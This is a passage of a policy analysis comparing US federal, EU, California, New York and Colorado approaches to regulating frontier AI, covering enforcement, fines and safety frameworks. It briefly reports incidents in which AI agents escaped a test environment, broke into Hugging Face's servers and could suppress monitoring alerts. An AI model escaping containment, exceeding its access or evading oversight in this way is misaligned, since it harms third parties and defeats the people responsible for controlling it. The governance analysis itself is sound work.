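Proving that a claim was misleading would usually be harder. "Robust" controls can mean almost anything, a company that misses a deadline can reply that it meant to keep it, and a company can't really break a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting. The strongest case would involve a false statement of present fact, such as a company announcing that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had helped to build them. That would be close to the Safe Harbor cases. A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, probably gives the FTC little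 basis for a case.

An FTC win might not cost the company much at first. In a first deception case, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company then violates that order. This makes the legal penalty for a first breach small in the inequality for when keeping a promise is in a company's interest. The FTC's investigative powers may matter more, because they raise the chance that someone discovers the breach.

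The FTC has begun to use those powers. On 30 September, the day after the signing, it disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to AI Central. The investigation concerns what the companies disclosed about a series of incidents with AI agents and how they had tried to contain them. The agency planned to demand documents and executives' testimony, and to question METR, which had audited several of the incidents. The investigation doesn't concern the accord, but it covers how companies keep models inside their tests, which the first layer is also meant to control.

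The FTC's independence from the accord is less clear. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines. He would have to decide whether to prosecute companies for breaking promises he helped supervise. Trump's list of the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of frontier models included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

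Private lawsuits don't depend on the administration's priorities. OpenAI faces a class action in California after one of its systems acted autonomously in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs are suing under a state computer fraud law, so they don't need to show that OpenAI broke any promise.

### Why companies that signed also want a law

A law would bind every competitor it covers, including those outside the accord, which would ease the pressure Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. Several signatories had spent September asking for binding federal oversight, and AI Central notes that the accord demands less than any of them had publicly sought.

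Some of them had also prepared an alternative. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the three companies planned their own standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for US stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers to join and has a government agency oversee it. The three AI companies can copy this structure, but they have no power to make other companies join.

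Amodei set out the fullest proposal in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for frontier companies, place evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. Under the accord, by contrast, an auditor reports a problem to the board and the company decides what to do. Amodei's plan would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

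OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though not as far towards legislation. It dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, according to AI Central. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But they proposed an agreement among the laboratories, which would have the same weakness as the accord if one of them refused.

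The signatories don't all agree. Amodei said after the September meeting that AI has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Huang said on the same occasion that innovation and safety did not conflict. Musk and Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied in May against an order that only invited companies to submit their models.

Congress isn't close to passing a general law on frontier AI. Duball describes it as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Technical progress is a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a legislature could still set the duties and let an agency update the tests. The bills on CAISI would do less, only making a voluntary testing body permanent. Members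 of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws, so federal action could reduce the number of binding rules.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Other officials distrust the companies' requests. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. Ferguson has publicly made a similar charge, that the laboratories' safety campaign is a way to shut out competitors through the cost of compliance.

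According to AI Central, the accord could have this effect if Congress turned its four layers into law. The six signatories would have written the rules and complied with them in advance, while smaller developers would have to build everything from nothing. Homewood and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that certain costs of a review stay the same however narrow its scope and may be too high for smaller companies. Desai also warns against audits that only the largest firms can afford. Open-weight developers would have a further difficulty because the first layer calls for monitoring during deployment, and they can't monitor models that other people run on their own computers.

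Lawmakers could deal with most of the cost problem by exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California does. The difficulty for open-weight models would remain. The charge of regulatory capture is credible in their case, but a model that nobody can monitor also poses a real danger.

Some of Amodei's proposals do not fit the charge well. The waiting period would apply to a company that had just built a much stronger model, and a government veto over training would mainly affect the largest developers. Both would slow the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. Compulsory audits are more open to suspicion, because the leading companies are already hiring auditors and will have helped decide what an audit involves. If the signatories' definition of an auditor became law, Desai's questions about who qualifies and who is independent would affect their competitors as well.

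## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU has written into law much of what companies promised at the White House and in Seoul. Its AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that signed the September accord and offers a model in the EU therefore has legal duties there on matters that US federal law leaves to the company's own promises.

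### What each tier requires

Eight of the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. They also cover reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. *Chapter II*, a guide to the bans, explains that no assessment or paperwork can make a banned practice lawful.

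Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A tool built for either purpose is illegal outright, but a general image generator is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks reasonable measures to prevent them.

A system is high-risk if a company sells it for one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check.

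A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the product's risks for as long as it is in use, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and automatic logs, let a recruiter overrule the ranking, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. It will then assess its own compliance and register the product in an EU database. For most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company checks this assessment before the product goes on sale. The Act relies on self-assessment here much as the voluntary schemes do, but an authority can later demand the records, fine the company or order the product off the market. A company can exempt a listed system that it thinks poses no significant risk, but it has to register the system and document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see.

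The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and disclose deepfakes and certain other artificial content, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Companies that make generators must also mark the output so that software can detect it. Makers of generators already on sale had until 2 December to comply.

Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and carry minimal risk. Their makers and users have one general duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Before the EU weakened this duty in July 2026, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

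General-purpose models have a separate tier because they have too many uses to be classified by use. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also give the companies that build on a model the information they need. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, according to interface, a European think tank.

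The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example by making it easier to develop weapons. The Act identifies these models mainly by a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Their providers have to notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

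The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts someone else's model as a provider only in exceptional cases. As a rough test, the adaptation has to take more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The threshold keeps most businesses that customise a model out of the tier, but someone could make a model more dangerous with much less computation.

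### The fines

Each maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The table shows the maximum fines for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Tier or breach | Duties apply from | Maximum fine | Maximum at €20bn turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 | €35m or 7% | €1.4bn |
| High-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | €15m or 3% | €600m |
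| High-risk products | 2 August 2028 | €15m or 3% | €600m |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | €15m or 3% | €600m |
| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | €15m or 3% | €600m |
| Misleading a national authority | With the duty concerned | €7.5m or 1% | €200m |

If this company used a banned system, the percentage would give 0.07 × €20 billion = €1.4 billion, 40 times the fixed sum. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, or below €750 million for fines over misleading information.

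For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is instead the lower of the two figures, except when they are fined as providers of general-purpose models. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €700,000 for using a banned system but up to €15 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand the full €15 million.

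The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the rules on fines for model providers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and let it respond to preliminary findings. The Commission considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model can each also bring a fine of up to 3%.

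These penalties raise the expected cost of breaking a promise, which a company weighs against what it would save. With a 20% chance of discovery, a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €120 million, enough to outweigh a saving of €50 million even if the company's reputation doesn't suffer. A €60 million fine, a tenth of the maximum, would have an expected cost of only €12 million. The deterrent therefore depends on how large the Commission's fines are in practice and on whether its power to demand evidence makes discovery more likely.

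### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while a much longer chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

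The safety chapter sets out a process for companies to follow before releasing such a model. The company considers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it describes how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It releases the model only when every risk is acceptable.

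Independent evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Much of this resembles the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and companies still choose how much risk is acceptable. But the code asks them to estimate the probability of harm, and a regulator sees their reasoning. None of the published frameworks tied such an estimate to a limit. The public sees much less than the regulator, because signatories publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can skip them for models no riskier than others already on the market.

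Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to prove they comply with the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes. The Commission has said these companies may receive more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work. The Commission also takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

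This arrangement avoids one weakness of purely voluntary commitments. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without breaking any law. A company that left the code, or weakened its framework until it required little, would still have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks and would have to convince the Commission that it was doing so.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation and particularly criticizing the copyright rules. Google signed despite worrying that the rules could slow AI in Europe. By January 2026, the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek,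 had not signed.

Meta's objection has some basis, since signatories accept detailed commitments on matters that the Act covers in general terms. But Meta still faces uncertainty if it doesn't sign, because it has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept. xAI's choice suggests that the safety measures were not the main obstacle for every critic.

### The first use of the new powers

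According to the European Commission, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with model providers about their risk management in the year before enforcement began, and most relevant providers signed the code. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can order a model off the market. Schwab and colleagues found bodies with a mandate to evaluate AI in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only the AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

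The Commission used the powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed the summer's hacking incidents. The Commission's spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright but didn't name the companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

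A request is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, so receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the Act. But the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model on the EU market, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacked when it missed the tests of Mythos 5.1.

The powers do not yet cover every model, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring those released before August 2025 into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office is also small for its task. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported before the powers took effect that 40 people there worked on AI safety. That is little more than one person for each company the Commission wrote to in August, and those companies employ most of the specialists. The think tank Pour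 Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Political pressure may also restrain the Commission. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The August requests don't show whether he is right, because asking an American company for documents provokes far less opposition in Washington than fining it would.

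The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the Act's bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them. It describes responsibility for enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. The lack of cases doesn't show whether companies have obeyed the bans.

The Commission has sometimes found another law more useful than the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over sexual images made with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act did not yet ban making such images. The EU added that ban in July, in the same amendment that postponed the high-risk rules.

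### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The official reason for the delay is that the standards bodies were late with the technical standards and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to the amendment's preamble, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The timing supports this account, since the first standard, EN 18286, came out only in July 2026, which would have left companies just weeks to apply it.

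In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop", which the Commission declined, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. That November the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which included a delay. *The Washington Effect*, from the US think tank CEPA, points to the new Commission's focus on competitiveness and the Trump administration's push for light regulation. These pressures and the late standards may both explain the change, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

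The chief executives had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules stayed on schedule. The Commission's proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to when the standards were ready, as Lawfare describes, but the final text sets fixed dates. Companies can plan around those dates, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

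The Omnibus also simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and some larger ones. It excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless the AI's failure would endanger people. AI in machinery will follow the EU's machinery law instead, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.

One objection is that the change penalises companies that prepared on time. In *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back*, written early in the debate, Foster (2025), a policy adviser at a consultancy, argued that stable and clear rules are among the main benefits of EU law and that the confusion over the Act put them at risk.

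The delay also leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. Someone rejected by a biased hiring or credit system in early 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but can't rely on the Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight. Part of this gap could last well beyond 2027, because a system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there, and its maker can keep selling new units, without meeting them as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The extra sixteen months give companies time to bring many more systems to market under this exemption. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline, and frequent updates will bring some of the others under the rules.

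Other critics think the EU has changed too little. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, written before the Omnibus, argued that the EU's simplification laws extend deadlines and cut reporting without reconsidering the substance of the rules. It noted that US companies had produced 40 large models in the previous year, Chinese companies 15 and European ones three, and suggested that the Act would widen the gap. These figures can't show that the Act caused the gap, because its duties for models had not begun when companies built them. They also show that most of the developers the EU wants to regulate are based elsewhere, so its influence abroad matters.

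### Influence outside Europe

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) explains it as the EU's ability to set rules for the world without anyone else's agreement. The effect can work through companies, which follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more, or through governments, which copy the rules. EU policymakers counted on this effect when they wrote the AI Act, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*.

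Privacy law is the usual example of EU rules changing what firms do in other countries. To comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no financial reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise a 2026 argument by J. Christoph that AI is different. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because building the model is the expensive part and keeping two sets of documents costs little. Christoph argues that EU rules could still affect frontier models sold elsewhere if the EU specifies its requirements early enough, because reducing a risk in those models may mean changing the model itself.

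M. V. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that this exception covers the code's whole safety chapter. Its measures apply to the model rather than to particular products, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. The code would therefore become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Each argument holds for some of the duties. A report to the AI Office can stay in Brussels, and a company can give technical documents only to its European customers. But anyone in the world can read a published summary of training data. A company that excludes certain works from its training data to respect copyright, or trains its model to refuse questions about weapons, changes the one model it sells everywhere. The results of tests for dangerous abilities also apply in every country, and stronger security for the model's weights protects everyone from their theft.

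Many safeguards, however, are separate from the model. A company could in principle run filters such as Anthropic's classifiers for European users only. This would save some computing costs, but the company would have to explain to other customers why it had switched the protection off. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Act's duties for providers begin when they place a model on the EU market, so the rules would have had little effect on that release.

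Even if companies follow the code worldwide, the EU may not be the reason. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what companies had already published about their practices. For most of the measures, it found relevant statements from at least five companies. Much of the code therefore collects existing practice, and a company that tests its models the same way everywhere may have done so before the code. The code would most clearly affect companies that had lagged behind. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts a larger effect, arguing that the code gives frontier developers a strong incentive to adopt safer practices, but it was published only two days after the code.

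Governments have copied the Act less than its drafters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru stood out for laws that echo the EU's, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Analysts it cites doubt that Peru can enforce its laws. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that none outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The EU's category of general-purpose AI has spread much further than the duties the Act attaches to it.

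South Korea took some of its ideas from the EU without copying its law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. In that model, governments pursue similar broad goals in their own ways and revise their rules as they learn from one another. On this view, other countries can learn from the EU's experience with the code and the delayed standards even if they reject its law, and they could learn as much from a failure as from a success. The Elcano Royal Institute, however, argues that other countries will take the Act as a model only if the rules are good.

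## California and New York: company safety frameworks written into law

California and New York have written into law a practice that AI companies began voluntarily. A large developer covered by California's law must publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

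### What SB 53 requires

The law has two tiers. The lower one covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the total, so a developer that uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations on the first run and 0.4 × 10^26 on further training is covered. The upper tier covers "large frontier developers", which meet the same threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. A small laboratory that belongs to a big company can therefore be in the upper tier.

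Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. It also may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or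 user's control.

Large developers have heavier duties:

- They must publish a framework on ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, external evaluators and the security of model weights, and comply with it.
- They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- With each new model they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far external evaluators took part.
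- They must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

A frontier developer may not stop staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it.

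The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

A penalty of that size gives a large company little reason to keep a costly promise, unless the state can prove many violations. SB 53 probably has more effect by making violations more likely to be discovered. It requires companies to publish documents that outsiders can compare with their conduct, and it protects the employees who know the most about that conduct.

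### Who decides what a framework contains

SB 53 lists the topics a company's safety framework must cover but leaves nearly all the content to the company, which chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. No official has to approve the framework, and the law doesn't require the company to promise to stop if the safeguards fail.

There are good reasons to rely on companies' own frameworks, because tests for several of the dangers are still unsettled and a statute would be slow to catch up with them. California's law also makes a difference to companies that did little voluntarily. A large developer that released a model without a report on its risks, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still objected that companies would spend their resources on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom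 signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

A company can comply fully with these laws while having a weak framework, and the published frameworks scored poorly against risk management in older industries. A company can also lawfully weaken its framework. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law required only that the company publish the change and its reasons. The law may even encourage vague promises, because precise ones make a company easier to sue. The EU's AI Act is stricter here because it separately requires companies to reduce systemic risk.

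Letting companies choose their safety methods is easier to defend than letting them set the limits on risk, because a developer knows better than an official how to test its model but has no special claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's expert panel recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for every AI company. One of the panel's four members was Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for licensed private regulators.

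### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

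Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes two main changes. The original act defined its upper tier by computation, while the final act uses California's revenue threshold. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

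| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the upper tier | More than $500m | More than $500m |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones |
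| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's shorter deadline matters in an emergency, but its new office may matter more over time because the New York department can write rules, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mostly collects reports. Those rules could make vague duties more specific without a new statute, but it will be unclear how far the department intends to go until it publishes some.

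### One developer under both laws

A hypothetical developer has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has no affiliates. It earned either $300 million or $2 billion last year.

| | Revenue of $300m | Revenue of $2bn |
|---|---|---|
| Tier in both states | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Safety framework | Not required in either state | Must publish and follow one in both |
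| Risk assessments in California's model report | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty in California | None under SB 53 | $1m per violation |
| Maximum penalty in New York | None; the attorney general can sue only large developers | $1m, then $3m |

A model has the same capabilities and potential for harm whether its developer is above or below the revenue line. The line spares young companies the cost of compliance, but it also means that the state learns least about a dangerous model when its developer is small. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation.

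Suppose the $2 billion developer discovers a reportable incident that doesn't put lives in imminent danger, and reports it to both states ten days later. The report would be five days early in California and a week late in New York. A $1 million penalty would equal 0.05% of the developer's revenue.

The EU would treat both versions of the company more severely. The model is 30 times above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With $2 billion in revenue, the company would face a maximum fine of 3%, or $60 million. With $300 million, 3% is only $9 million, so the fixed maximum of €15 million would apply instead.

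### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that the company had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model couldn't do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test for this ability.

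The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows how much depends on how the company words its own plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the company's servers, exposed a different weakness. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. SB 53 did not require it to, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

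The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some later discoveries, such as agents that could suppress OpenAI's monitoring alerts, might fit that category. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported them, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's anonymised summaries aren't due to begin until January 2027.

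In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It proposed including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The company had opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, but under older law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition and alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times, misled the public and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*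 (Associated Press, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The choice of law affects the remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. A court might count 80 incidents as 80 violations, in which case each defendant would owe $200,000. The state also wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits, which could cost far more than either penalty. In September, Bonta named SB 53 as one of the laws the state was using to hold laboratories accountable, but he does not appear to have sought a penalty under it by early December.

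California has begun to add outside checks. Two laws that Newsom signed in September create a registry of AI auditors, with duties from 2029, and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In November the governor's panel went further. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists its proposals, which include:

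- a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, instead of 15 days;
- state licences for auditors, and possibly state officials who assign them to companies;
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees;
- a power to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. Several of the recommendations revive ideas from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

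### Colorado narrows its law

Colorado regulated the uses of AI instead of the most capable models. Its 2024 act covered high-risk systems and focused on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated decisions. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing it until the court decided xAI's request for a longer block.

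Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May. The new law (Faegre Drinker, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses that use automated tools for decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing will have to notify people beforehand. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision will have a right to an explanation and an appeal. The state must write detailed rules before it can enforce the law.

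A rejected job applicant would therefore learn that software had played a part and could contest the result, but would have to notice the problem first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", which might have caught a biased tool before it rejected anyone.

The lawsuits probably added pressure, but they don't fully explain the retreat. A state working group had proposed the replacement text in March, before the judge's order, and Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled on its legality.

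### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, a valid federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general protested against a later attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill.

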